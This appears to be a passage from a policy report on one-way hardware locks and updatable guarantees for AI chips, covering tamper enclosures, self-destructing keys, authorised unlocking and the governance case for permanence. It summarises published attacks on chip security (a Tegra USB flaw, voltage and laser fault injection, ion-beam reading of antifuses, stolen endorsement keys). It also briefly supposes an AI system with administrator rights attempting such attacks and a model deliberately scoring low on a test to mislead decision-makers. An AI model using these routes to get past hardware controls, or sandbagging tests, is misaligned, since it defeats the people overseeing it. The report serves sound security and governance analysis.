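This enclosure needs no battery, because the key does not exist while the device is off. But producing a key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a thousandth of a second, so an attacker could break in while the chip was running with a good key already loaded. Using the key to guard firmware is also risky. Every chip of a model normally runs the same firmware, so one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak a readable copy that would work for all of them. A better design would make each chip need its own key to prove its identity when it requests a licence.

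The circuit also has to tolerate some change in the mesh, or the enclosure will lose its key in normal use as the mesh warms up and ages. But if it tolerates too much, a fine probe might get through without altering the key.

### Erasing keys and destroying chips

When a sensor detects a breach, the least destructive permanent response is to erase the secret keys. This protects confidential data and encrypted model weights, as long as the chip also wipes any readable copy from its memory. But it may leave the processor intact, and an attacker might still be able to use it with other firmware and an unencrypted model.

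To prevent that, the response has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and colleagues favour thousands or millions of antifuses spread among the chip's circuits, so that a multiplier, for example, stops working once its antifuse is set. Nearby capacitors would store enough energy to set them even if an attacker cut the power. Nobody can reset an antifuse by adding electrons, but the 2024 report leaves open whether an automated ion beam could repair large numbers of them. If the chip's design is already final, a manufacturer could add larger capacitors that send a damaging voltage into the chip, or a reactive material that burns it.

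Eric Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues at the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell Technology have built a circuit that destroys itself electrically. Harper reports in *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* that they demonstrated it on a test chip made with a 3-nanometre process. Raising the voltage on the lines to the key can ruin the chip's PUF in two ways. One breaks a connection by electromigration, as in a fuse. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors made for less than 1 volt, so their insulation fails and they short-circuit.

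The test chip is good evidence that chips made with a modern manufacturing process can include a self-destructing key. Hunt-Schroeder says the purpose is to make a chip useless when its owner has finished with it. In an AI chip, destroying the key would stop the arithmetic circuits only if they could not run without it. The demonstration covered the key's destruction, but a tamper response also needs a sensor to trigger it. Another team at the same conference presented an alarm for probing attacks that might work as that sensor.

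A much cruder approach uses commercial detonators. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) summarises eight tests that licensed specialists carried out on Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

The speaker considers the method reliable and ready for immediate use, which goes further than these results support. The arrangement changed from test to test, so the results show that some arrangements can work, but not how often any one of them would. People also set off every charge deliberately. Future work includes connecting the charge to a tamper sensor and developing a certified container that would let people ship and handle the device without a licence. A data-centre operator or an insurer might want to see both before letting technicians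 work beside the device.

### Dead batteries and false alarms

Active sensors need power even when the server is off, and Petrie and colleagues would treat the loss of battery power as tampering. Otherwise an attacker could disconnect the battery, wait and then open the box. But this also means that a chip left in a warehouse until its battery runs out destroys itself. During shipping, a customs X-ray may set off a radiation sensor, and a night in an unheated cargo hold may be mistaken for an attempt to freeze the memory.

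The manufacturer could ship the enclosure unarmed and have an inspector arm it on site, but then the sensors would miss any tampering in transit. The BSides speaker instead wants the sensor and the destructive response active from the factory, to protect chips from interception. A PUF enclosure partly avoids the dilemma, because it can travel without power and reveal any damage to its walls the first time it starts.

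False alarms will also happen in normal use. The 2024 report gives no rate for them and says only that it will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors. Calibration may be harder than for bank equipment, because GPUs get hotter. For N enclosures that each have a probability p of a false alarm in a year, the expected number of alarms is

Np.

With 10,000 chips in separate enclosures, ten working chips would destroy themselves each year if p = 0.1%, and a hundred would if p = 1%. An enemy might also set off alarms on purpose, for instance by turning off the cooling in a data hall, so Petrie and colleagues ask for sensors that nobody can trigger on a large scale.

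OpenTitan separates temporary shutdown from permanent scrapping, which suggests a graded response. An abnormal temperature would stop the chip until someone had inspected it. Loss of battery power would erase its keys, which the manufacturer might be able to replace after an inspection. Only a cut in the mesh would destroy the chip. The drawback is that attackers will look for ways to make tampering resemble an environmental fault.

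### Cooling and repair

A sealed box also has to let heat out, and Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. One option is to run the protective wall between the chip and its cooler. For a wall of thickness L and thermal conductivity k, a chip of area A that gives off q watts raises the temperature across the wall by

ΔT = qL / (kA).

Petrie and colleagues calculate the temperature difference across two centimetres of copper for a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres. It is about 42 °C, so the chip would reach 62 °C if the outside were at 20 °C. That is acceptable, but with 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be about 73 °C. The copper wall therefore has to be thin, which leaves less room for sensors.

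The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, which has been proposed for both air and liquid cooling. For air cooling, the wall could be a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe, with radio sensors checking its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs favour small enclosures. Suppose 5% of chips need attention in a year, a figure chosen for the example. A box with one chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair, and the operator can swap the whole box as she would swap a faulty chip today. A sealed rack of 72 has a chance of

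1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%.

*Technical Options* suggests including spare chips so that the rack can keep running after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in the grid that Google uses for its TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. A single breach of a large enclosure also gives the attacker every chip inside.

### An authorised unlocking, step by step

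The following procedure combines these pieces for the eight-chip server from the beginning. It is a sketch that no one has built or tested. The AI chips and a security processor sit in a sealed, battery-backed enclosure, and a replaceable module outside it holds the lock's record. The security processor stores n, the number of modules it has accepted, in burned fuses. The authorisers in this example are five key holders, and unlocking needs three of them.

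1. The operator asks for an unlocking and gives a reason, such as a faulty evaluation. The security processor produces a signed report with its identity, the count n, a fresh random number and the state of its tamper sensors.
2. The key holders check the report and the reason separately. If at least three agree, each signs a permission that names this server, one new module, the number n + 1, the random number and an expiry date.
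3. The manufacturer sends the new module directly to an inspector. The permission travels by another route, so a thief who intercepts either has only half of what is needed.
4. At the data centre, the inspector compares the server's identity and seals with earlier photographs. If a seal is broken or a sensor has recorded a breach, the visit ends and the case becomes an investigation.
5. A technician shuts the server down, removes the old module and inserts the new one while the inspector watches. The enclosure stays closed and its sensors stay on.
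6. The inspector adds a signature with a key that she carries on her own device. The security processor checks it along with the other three, and tests the new module with a random number. It then burns one fuse, which raises the count to n + 1, and starts the server in the open state.
7. The inspector fits and photographs a new seal, takes the old module away for examination and records the visit where all five key holders can read it.

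The count prevents an operator from escaping a restriction by reinstalling an old module. Suppose a technician replaces module 4 with module 5 during routine maintenance, while the server is unrestricted, and module 5 later records a restriction. Without the count, the operator could reinstall module 4, which has no record of the restriction.

Requiring three signatures out of five guards against dishonesty without making the lock too dependent on any one person. If each key holder is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least three are available 99% of the time, but all five are available only 59% of the time. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular request, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.1%. Both calculations are too optimistic if a government can put pressure on all five at once, which is a reason to give the inspector a separate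 key and a separate employer.

If the enclosure has already destroyed its chips, a new module cannot restore them. The operator then has to replace the enclosure and everything in it, even if a flat battery caused the destruction.

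## How hardware locks have been broken

An authorised unlocking takes three key holders, an inspector and a technician with a new part, so an operator who wants her server back may try to bypass the process. The lock is supposed to make that impossible without changing the hardware. Nobody can test this claim on a finished AI lock, but attackers have spent years trying to break chips with many of the same parts, including permanent start-up code, one-time-programmable memory and signature checks.

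The rule δ(restricted, c) = restricted covers the commands a designer thought of, on a chip that works correctly. Attackers have sent chips input that the designers handled wrongly, and have physically disturbed chips to cause errors. They have also read secrets out of the silicon and used keys from one machine to deceive the owners of others. Several of these attacks changed no fuses.

### A flaw in permanent start-up code

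*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra mobile chips, including the one in the Nintendo Switch. The chips' start-up code is read-only and includes a recovery mode for repairing a device over USB. Recovery mode runs only signed commands, but it responds to routine requests from the connected computer before checking any signature. For a few of these requests, the computer could set the length of the response. An overlong response overwrote the processor's working memory, so an attacker's program could take over from the start-up code.

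The attack needed only a computer and a USB cable. The attacker's program ran before the chip applied its usual restrictions, so it could read the keys stored in the fuses and start any software at the highest level of privilege. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the attacker needs physical access to the USB port and a way to force a restart into recovery mode. The attacker therefore has to be at the device or control a computer already plugged into it, but doesn't have to replace or alter any part of the chip.

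Temkin had no fix for devices already sold. Nvidia had provided a way to patch the start-up code by programming additional fuses, but burning the fuse that marks a device as ready for sale irreversibly blocks access to those further fuses, so the flaw was permanent.

The same kind of flaw would defeat a hardware lock that relied on start-up code to read its record and set the chip's limits. It would do less damage if circuits read the record directly, as OpenTitan's life-cycle signals allow, because running a different program does not change what those circuits receive.

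### Voltage faults on a server processor

Fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it makes an error. It can work even if the code has no flaw.

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that serves as their root of trust. It checks firmware signatures and protects the keys that keep a cloud customer's data unreadable to the company running the server. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) made this security processor accept firmware signed with their own key by briefly lowering its supply voltage while the start-up code was checking whether the key belonged to AMD. The check wrongly accepted their key once in every 500 to 800 attempts.

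The equipment, a microcontroller board and a device for rewriting flash memory, cost about $42. After a failed attempt, the board restarted the processor and tried again, making an attempt about every three seconds. On the newest of the three processors, 6 of 4,653 attempts succeeded, or 0.129%. The researchers report that a success took 46.5 minutes on average on that processor and 13.5 minutes on the oldest. They warn that successes come unevenly, so the averages do not give a worst case. Preparing a server for the attack took less than four hours.

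The researchers soldered wires to the motherboard but did not alter the processor, so the attack did not involve the kind of hardware change the lock requires. *faulTPM* (2023) reports extending the attack to AMD's Ryzen processors and to laptops, using connections that needed no soldering. The board used for the attack is small enough to stay inside a server's case, where it could repeat the attack at every restart.

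An attacker can sometimes cause voltage faults without any wires. Buhren and Krachenfels cite earlier work in which researchers caused errors in a protected area of Intel processors through the software interface that adjusts the processor's voltage. Patched systems block attackers from that interface. An AI system with administrator rights could attempt the same attack on any chip that still lets software adjust its voltage, so a locked chip must not allow this.

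AMD cannot repair the start-up code with an update because the code is read-only. For future chips, Buhren and Krachenfels favour circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, but they expect the circuits to miss some faults. They add that electromagnetic pulses can cause errors without interfering with the power supply.

### Five attacks on a locked microcontroller

The RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, has the kind of voltage monitor that Buhren and Krachenfels recommend. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the one-time-programmable memory of a locked chip. When nobody succeeded within the month allowed, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. By then four entries had succeeded, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. The security firm Hextree,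 which the company had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five attacks. The separate *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* lists what each attack needs and warns that the physical changes to the chip are irreversible and may destroy it.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Preparation of the chip | Remedy for the original chips |
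|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting power to the antifuse memory | Disabled processor cores and debugging come back | Physical modification | None |
| Voltage fault during a restart | Unsigned code runs | None | Turn off the restart function involved |
| Laser fault during a signature check | Unsigned firmware runs | Part of the package ground away | None |
| Two electromagnetic faults | Protected memory can be read and written | None | Turn off updates over USB |
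| Imaging with an ion beam | Secret bits, read in pairs | Exposure to the beam | Store secrets in a different pattern |

Aedan Cullen's attack, the first in the table, comes closest to reopening a hardware lock. The RP2350 reads its security settings from antifuses when it starts. To detect power failures, it also reads a known check word at nearly the same time, on the assumption that a failure would corrupt both. But if the memory lost power at the wrong moment, it could keep returning the last word it had read correctly, which was the check word. The chip then treated the check word as its settings, which happened to turn debugging on.

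The antifuses still held the correct settings, but the chip started in a state that those settings prohibit. A one-way transition therefore requires both a permanent record and a chip that reads it correctly every time. A designer could at least choose a check word that means "restricted" if the chip reads it as the state. OpenTitan's two further comparisons between its copy and the memory cells might also have detected the substitution, although no one has reported trying this attack on it.

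The laser attack avoided the voltage monitors because light can disturb a circuit while the supply voltage stays steady. Kévin Courdesses built the equipment himself, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) cites it as an example of laser systems that now cost less than €1,000. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection Rig* reports another published design that costs about $500. Fraktal says earlier laboratory equipment cost hundreds of thousands of euros. These prices don't include labor. Marius Muench describes his voltage attack, which needed no laser, as a several-month project with many dead ends.

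Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that a new revision of the chip fixed four of the five weaknesses. The fix changed some of the wiring layers, including those that hold the start-up code, so Raspberry Pi could not apply it to chips that customers already had. By then the company had sold more than half a million boards that use the RP2350. It stopped making the old version and withdrew its remaining stock.

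In a second contest, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for extracting a key by measuring the chip's power use during decryption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, and that the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier. This is some evidence that careful hardening works, at least against people who would do the work for $20,000. But the contest only tested whether the chip leaks a key, and a lock also needs protection against faults that make it misread its state.

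### Imaging and editing the circuit

The last attack in the table reads antifuses directly. A team at the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that can both image and cut tiny structures, to make programmed cells visible. For two neighbouring cells a and b, the image shows

a OR b,

which is 1 if either cell is programmed. The team believes that more work on each bit could separate the two. The attack was slow and expensive, according to Raspberry Pi, but the new revision does not fix the weakness, because it lies in the memory cells themselves.

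The suggested remedy is to store each secret bit as either 01 or 10. The OR of the two stored bits is always 1, so the image looks the same whatever the secret is. This is the complement encoding described earlier, which suits keys but not a state that has to advance.

An attacker who can read antifuses could extract keys stored in them, such as the private key that *Tessera* uses to tie a model to one chip, and then decrypt the model elsewhere. Reading antifuses would not reopen the lock on the original chip, because the lock's state is not secret.

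To lift the restriction itself, an attacker would have to repair a fuse, cut the connection an antifuse has made, or alter the circuit that enforces the record. These attacks are consistent with the lock's definition, which rules out only reopening by software. They are probably the hardest to repeat on thousands of chips. bunnie studios estimates that a laboratory with well-trained staff and a few million dollars' worth of equipment has a good chance of extracting a key from almost any permanent memory. The hard part is locating the key on the chip. Once someone has done that for one model, extracting the key from each further chip might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take days. Those estimates are for reading the memory, and it is likely to cost more to edit a modern processor without ruining it.

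### Between the chip and its memory

An attacker may also read or alter data on the connections between chips. *CloakLM*, for example, warns that model weights are readable in an AI chip's main memory. If the lock's record is in a separate part, someone could insert a device that intercepts the chip's query and returns "open". That device can't reuse an old answer if the separate part signs a fresh random number each time, as the replaceable module in the unlocking procedure does.

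Encrypting the connection may not be enough if an attacker can make the chip do the decryption. Precursor's main chip, for example, loads its encrypted configuration from a memory chip beside it. In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar published a flaw in the silicon of this family of chips. Anyone who has the encrypted file and access to the chip's debugging port can use the chip to decrypt the file without learning the key. The researchers suggested a workaround, but Precursor's makers tried it and found several easy ways around it. The device's resistance to this attack therefore depends on the glue over its memory chip and debugging port. The makers estimate that an attacker could get past the glue with a precision milling machine, but would destroy the device in the process.

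### Keys that work on other machines

In the AMD attack, Buhren and Krachenfels took over the security processor and then extracted the server processor's endorsement key. The second result may matter more than the first. Each AMD server processor uses its endorsement key to sign reports about itself, and a customer checks the signature to confirm that her software is running on a genuine, protected processor. Anyone who has the extracted key can sign a false report on any computer, and the report will pass the customer's check.

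AMD had tried to limit such damage by giving each firmware version its own key. In simplified form, with a single version number v from 0 to 255, the chip starts from a secret s₂₅₅ that it derives from its fuses, and calculates

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ),

where H is a hash function. The key for version v comes from sᵥ. Because nobody knows a practical way to reverse H, someone who steals s₇ can calculate the keys for versions 6, 5 and below, but not for version 8. An update to version 8 should therefore make the stolen key useless. It is a ratchet made of mathematics instead of fuses. However, the researchers' own firmware could claim to be version 255, and the start-up code then handed it the secret at the top of the chain. From that they could calculate the key for every version, including those AMD had not yet written.

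The researchers concluded that customers must regard these reports as broken on all three processor generations they tested. Their attack on the root of trust required physical access to one processor, which could be in the attacker's own workshop. The attacker could then use the key with software alone, against a target machine anywhere.

A hardware attack on one chip can yield a key that is as easy to copy as software. The operator of a data centre could use a key from one dismantled AI chip to convince an inspector that the whole data centre is restricted, or to obtain encrypted weights that a developer releases only to guarded chips. Giving every chip a different key does not prevent this if whoever is checking accepts a report from any genuine chip. The inspector has to keep a list of which chip is in which server, and cancel the keys of chips that are missing or have appeared in two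 places. AMD's older endorsement keys could not be cancelled.

An authoriser's signing keys are more valuable to a thief, who could use them to issue unlimited licences. Petrie acknowledges this risk in a paper on off-switches and suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing, and using separate keys for different batches of chips. But if a million chips were divided into 100 equal batches, a thief with one key could still license 10,000 chips, the number that Petrie wants to keep from an attacker.

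If a valid signature is enough to lift the restriction, someone who steals the signing key can defeat the lock without changing the hardware. A fuse that blocks further licences would stop a thief who has the licensing key, but if firmware enforces the restriction, it would not stop one who has the manufacturer's firmware key.

### How far these cases apply to AI chips

The RP2350 is a small, cheap chip, and AMD designed its security processor to protect data in the cloud rather than to restrain the server's owner. An AI chip could have stronger defences. Petrie gives several reasons to expect this, but they are all design arguments that nobody has tested on a physical chip.

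The smallest structures on advanced AI chips are finer than the resolution of the most common ion-beam tools, which makes the circuits harder to edit. Designers could also place security circuits inside a stack of memory chips, where an attacker would have trouble reaching them. But finer beams exist, and small structures help only against attackers who need to see or cut them. The voltage attack on AMD's processors needed no information about the chip's internal layout, and Courdesses reached his target with a laser through the back of the chip. IOActive has not tried its imaging technique on other manufacturing processes, so its result is only weak evidence for or against the technique working on a 5-nanometre chip.

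Petrie's main answer to fault injection is the sheer number of security blocks. An attacker who can disturb one check in several hundred attempts would have to do so thousands of times on a single chip. Whether this is as hard as it sounds depends on what a failed attempt does. If each failure crashes the chip, every block's allowance returns to zero and the attacker has to start again, so the chance of thousands of successes in a row is practically nil. If a failure does nothing, the attacker can work through the blocks one by one. At AMD's rate of one success in 775 attempts, 10,000 blocks would take

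10,000 × 775 = 7.75 million attempts.

At a thousandth of a second each, that would take a little over two hours. The rate comes from a very different chip, so this is only an illustration. Petrie proposes adding fault detectors that reset a block's allowance when triggered. They would probably be more useful if one detection reset the whole chip, but a false alarm would then interrupt an honest customer's work.

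The off-switch would also vary the timing of its checks, so that one pulse could not hit many blocks at once. The RP2350 gives some reason to doubt this defense. It also inserts random delays, but Hextree found that an attacker can measure them from outside. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how hard it is to cause several faults reliably when the timing is uncertain. Still, Hextree's attack needed two well-timed faults, far fewer than 10,000.

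One of Petrie's backup designs, the block that relies on a list of secret bits, has a weakness that is easy to miss because the estimate of its security looks reasonable. Each block holds 10,000 bits, and a monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them. In the worst case, an attacker who has recorded every licence knows half the bits after five years. A typical request then contains 25 unknown bits, so the attacker would need about 2²⁵ guesses, which would take a year at one guess a second.

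But the number of unknown bits varies between requests. About one request in 6,500 has 12 or fewer, which an attacker can cover with 2¹² = 4,096 guesses. If the block replaces an unanswered request with a new one every second, an attacker can wait for an easy one and succeed in about three hours. Requiring more bits per licence or limiting the number of requests would fix this. It is a small fault in a sketch of a secondary design, and easy to correct before manufacture.

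AI chips are also worth more to an attacker than a one-dollar microcontroller. A $20,000 prize was enough to attract four successful entries within five months. The developer of a restricted model might gain millions of dollars by unlocking its servers, and a state might value access for reasons other than money. As bunnie studios points out, the absence of a known attack is not evidence of strong security, and few people would have tried to break a lock that had just gone on sale.

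### What it costs to open one server or a thousand

The earlier formula for the cost of an attack, D + cN, shows how much the kind of break matters. Here N is the number of chips instead of machines.

The figures in this table are invented, but they are in the range that bunnie studios gives for reading keys. They assume developing an attack (D) costs $5 million and applying it to one chip (c) costs $20,000, or nothing for a software flaw or a stolen key. The last row adds a chip price of $30,000 and assumes the attack destroys half the chips, so each working chip costs ($20,000 + $30,000)/0.5 = $100,000.

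| Kind of break | 8 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw or stolen key | $5 million | $5 million |
| Physical attack, every chip survives | $5.16 million | $205 million |
| Physical attack, half the chips survive | $5.8 million | $1.005 billion |

Petrie assumes an adversary with about $1 billion. A physical attack costing $205 million would use about a fifth of that budget, but if it destroyed half the chips, it would use all of it. The share of chips that survive could therefore matter more than the price of the laboratory, which supports Petrie's plan to put security circuits right beside essential ones.

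If each chip takes three days to open, one laboratory can open about 120 a year, so opening 10,000 within a year requires more than 80 laboratories. At $3 million each, the laboratories would cost about $250 million, on top of the $200 million for the work on the chips. A secret project might find it easier to raise the money than to hide 80 laboratories and their staff.

For one server with eight chips, the physical work adds only $160,000, or about 3%, to the $5 million development cost. The person who wants the server may not have to pay for development, because someone else could develop the attack and sell it. Temkin warned in 2018 that a group was planning to sell a similar attack on the Tegra chip. The makers of Precursor think that someone with a couple of hundred thousand dollars could start a business recovering keys from their devices. A customer of such a business would pay closer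 to the cost of the physical work (cN) than the cost of development (D). The lock is therefore weakest in the case this report began with, where a single server is enough to help someone make a virus.

The model also depends on c being large. If an attack like the one on AMD's processors worked on an AI chip, 10,000 sets of the $42 equipment would cost $420,000. Someone would still have to open every server, so the lock would meet a loose reading of its promise. But the attack would cost less than a software flaw that took $5 million to find.

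### AI systems and permanent code

None of the winning attacks on the RP2350 worked through software alone. This supports the strongest claim for the lock, that it can hold against an AI system with no physical access. The support is limited because the contestants were people who worked for at most a few months and were free to attack the chip physically if that was easier.

AI systems are getting better at finding flaws, as GPT-6 Astra's two discoveries in V8 suggest. V8 is a large program with public source code. Start-up code is small, but manufacturers often keep it secret, so an attacker must first obtain a copy. Temkin and the AMD researchers both extracted copies from real chips. One copy is enough because every chip of the same model contains the same code. An AI system could then search the code for flaws for as long as its operator wished.

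Better tools for finding flaws help both the attackers and the makers of ordinary software, because makers can find flaws too and fix them with updates. The designer of code built permanently into a chip can use only the tools that exist before manufacture, while attackers can search the same code with each new AI model for as long as the chip is in use.

A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose attackers find a serious flaw at an average rate of λ per year. If the rate is constant, the chance that the code survives T years is

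e^(−λT).

At an invented rate of 0.05 breaks per year, a lock has about a 78% chance of surviving five years. If AI systems make the search for flaws ten times as fast, that chance falls to about 8%. If the manufacturer also uses similar systems to remove nine in ten flaws before production, the rate returns to 0.05 and the chance to 78%. But models that appear two years later may find the remaining flaws.

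Designers can improve these odds by keeping the permanent part very small. A circuit that only compares a few fuses with a fixed pattern has far fewer possible mistakes than a recovery mode that communicates over USB, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its logic is correct. Such a proof would have ruled out the Tegra flaw, but it would not rule out attacks that use a laser pulse or a drop in voltage, because it assumes that the circuit behaves as designed. Muench's attack exploited a gap of this kind. The code that accepted the restart command was protected against faults, but the function that carried it out did not check the values it received, and the compiler happened to arrange its instructions so that skipping one of them was enough for the attack to succeed.

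## What permanence costs and what it buys

Nobody can patch the flaws in a permanent lock, and a restriction triggered by mistake lasts until a technician replaces the part. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if a reversible safeguard would probably fail when it mattered. The argument that it would fail has three premises: people will push to turn off any safeguard that can be turned off, the people in charge will sometimes give in or believe false evidence, and rivals will trust a promise only if whoever made it cannot break it.

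### Pressure to switch a safeguard off

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a good test of the first premise. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

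Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had come close to some thresholds. Its tests could not settle whether they had crossed them, so it had a weak case for asking other companies to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the policy's higher security standards alone. In a further statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, identifies competition as the new policy's main justification. A company that slows down alone falls behind, and less careful developers may take the lead.

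Anthropic weakened the pledge before dropping it. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could make each change on its own. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objects that nobody has committed to a pause if they "can simply change the commitment any time".

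The case is weaker evidence about safeguards already in operation, because Anthropic dropped a promise about the future before it had to keep it and left its existing protections in place. A hardware lock would preserve a restriction that is already in effect.

Pressure to lift a safeguard may also be justified, because needs change. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision at Anthropic, makes this case in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes the wrong action harder if its author predicted the future well, and the right action harder if not. The old policy, for example, led Anthropic to focus on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He thinks the limits were a reasonable choice but worries that they drew effort away from many smaller security improvements.

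The policy went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. Version 3.0 redefined the threshold for automated AI research and removed radiological and nuclear risks. If a manufacturer had sealed the first version into a chip in late 2023, the chip would have been enforcing outdated rules by about halfway through a five-year working life.

### Decision-makers who give in or believe false evidence

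Someone who wants to lift a safeguard will usually argue that the danger is small, and may come to believe it. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and used its exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, whether or not that was true. Karnofsky accepts that vaguer policies leave more room for such motivated reasoning.

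Decision-makers can also act in good faith on false evidence. An executive might lift a restriction because someone doctored a test report, or because the model deliberately scored low on a new test. With a hardware lock, several key holders would have to accept the same evidence, and they would have more time to discover the deception before a technician reached the machine.

But the people who decide when to impose the restriction are also fallible, and the threshold they apply may be wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later the company had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either, though the results of a large randomised trial were still to come. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available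 by the time such studies finish. If a one-way lock had closed in May 2025, it would have made the precaution permanent while the level of risk was still unclear.

Permanence can also shift pressure from the decision to reopen the lock to the decision to close it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic revised its policy partly because the old one discouraged the company from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. An evaluator whose signature would permanently restrict a data centre would have a stronger reason to hesitate. Outside evaluators would feel this pressure less than employees, unless the developer could choose who tested its next model.

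Losing keys is another human error that can make a lock more permanent than anyone intended. Suppose five people hold the keys for unlocking, three signatures are enough, and each key has a 2% chance per year of being lost for good. After ten years, each key survives with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and there is about a 5% chance that fewer than three keys remain and nobody can authorise an unlocking. If the lock needed all five signatures, that chance would be 64%.

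If the chip accepted changes to its list of keys, the remaining holders could replace a lost key. But a group with enough keys to change the list could also remove everyone else from it. A fixed list prevents such a takeover, but it also prevents replacement, so lost keys accumulate.

### Promises that rivals can believe

Anthropic's worry about falling behind is a reason not to pause unilaterally, and also a reason to want a lock that every developer has. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, sets the goal that all sides should be highly confident that "no player has the technical option" of breaking the rules on its own. Penalties may not provide this confidence, because a catastrophe could make punishment afterwards pointless. A lock on only one company's servers doesn't provide it either, and may encourage rivals to go faster because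 they know that company will stay restricted.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the choice for two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one state breaks it, both race, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability w, and winning is worth U. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

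U(1 − d)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, this holds as long as w is below about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit drops to about 0.56. According to the paper, a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting than it is in the model.

According to the paper, enforced rules may raise w even though they make cheating harder. If a state secretly finds a way round the restrictions on its own chips, its rival's chips stay restricted even after the rival finds out. Under an agreement that only checks what each side does, the rival could respond at once. Physical locks would add to the delay. At the rate assumed earlier, ten technicians would need about six weeks to reopen 10,000 chips, even if every key holder agreed on the first day.

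Enforcement has the advantage if breaking the rules for a few hours could do catastrophic damage, because a response would come too late. *International Security Applications* describes such rapid damage as possible but not currently very plausible.

A flaw that nobody can patch, like the one in the Tegra chips, weakens the promise further. A state that found such a flaw might unlock all its chips with software, while its rival, unaware of the flaw, would still need technicians to unlock its own. Even if both sides knew about the flaw, each would have to trust the other not to exploit it, and the lock was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

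The authoriser is a weak point too. A company that can reopen its servers with someone else's consent hasn't given up that option, and rivals have to trust whoever gives the consent. The authoriser could quickly approve unlocking for a favoured company, or refuse to correct a false alarm until a disfavoured one made concessions. Requiring a technician makes improper unlocking slower and easier to notice, but it doesn't protect against an improper refusal.

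### How updatable rules work

Unlike a permanent lock, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose can be updated. Nobody should be able to open the device's enclosure without disabling the chip, but agreed parties can change the rules that the guarantee processor inside enforces. The Washington think tank IFP argues that such hardware must accept updates so that its operators can patch flaws, respond to new threats and follow changes in policy. Updates meet several of the objections to permanence, because operators can correct a wrong or outdated threshold with a new file instead of replacing hardware.

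*International Security Applications* and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describe an update process that could run as follows:

1. The approvers, probably a few major states or blocs, agree on new firmware containing the rules. Each signs its hash with a secret key.
2. The chip's owner loads the firmware and signatures by any convenient route. A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, can deliver them without letting anything out.
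3. The guarantee processor ignores signatures from unknown signers and counts each known signer once. It accepts the update if it has enough valid signatures. In the basic version, every approver must sign.
4. After installing the new version, the processor refuses to go back to an older one.
5. The update expires after, say, three months. If the owner has not installed a successor by then, the chip stops or falls back to a more restrictive set of basic rules.

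Expiry is necessary because an owner has little reason to install stricter rules voluntarily. But it also lets a single approver threaten the whole system by refusing to sign the next update until the others give in. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from expiry could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

To prevent this, a smaller number of signatures could extend the current rules without changing them. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, but with three approvers, any two could then block an extension and make demands of the third. *International Security Applications* suggests that each approver could keep its key in a guarded device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting updates, but the details still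 need research.

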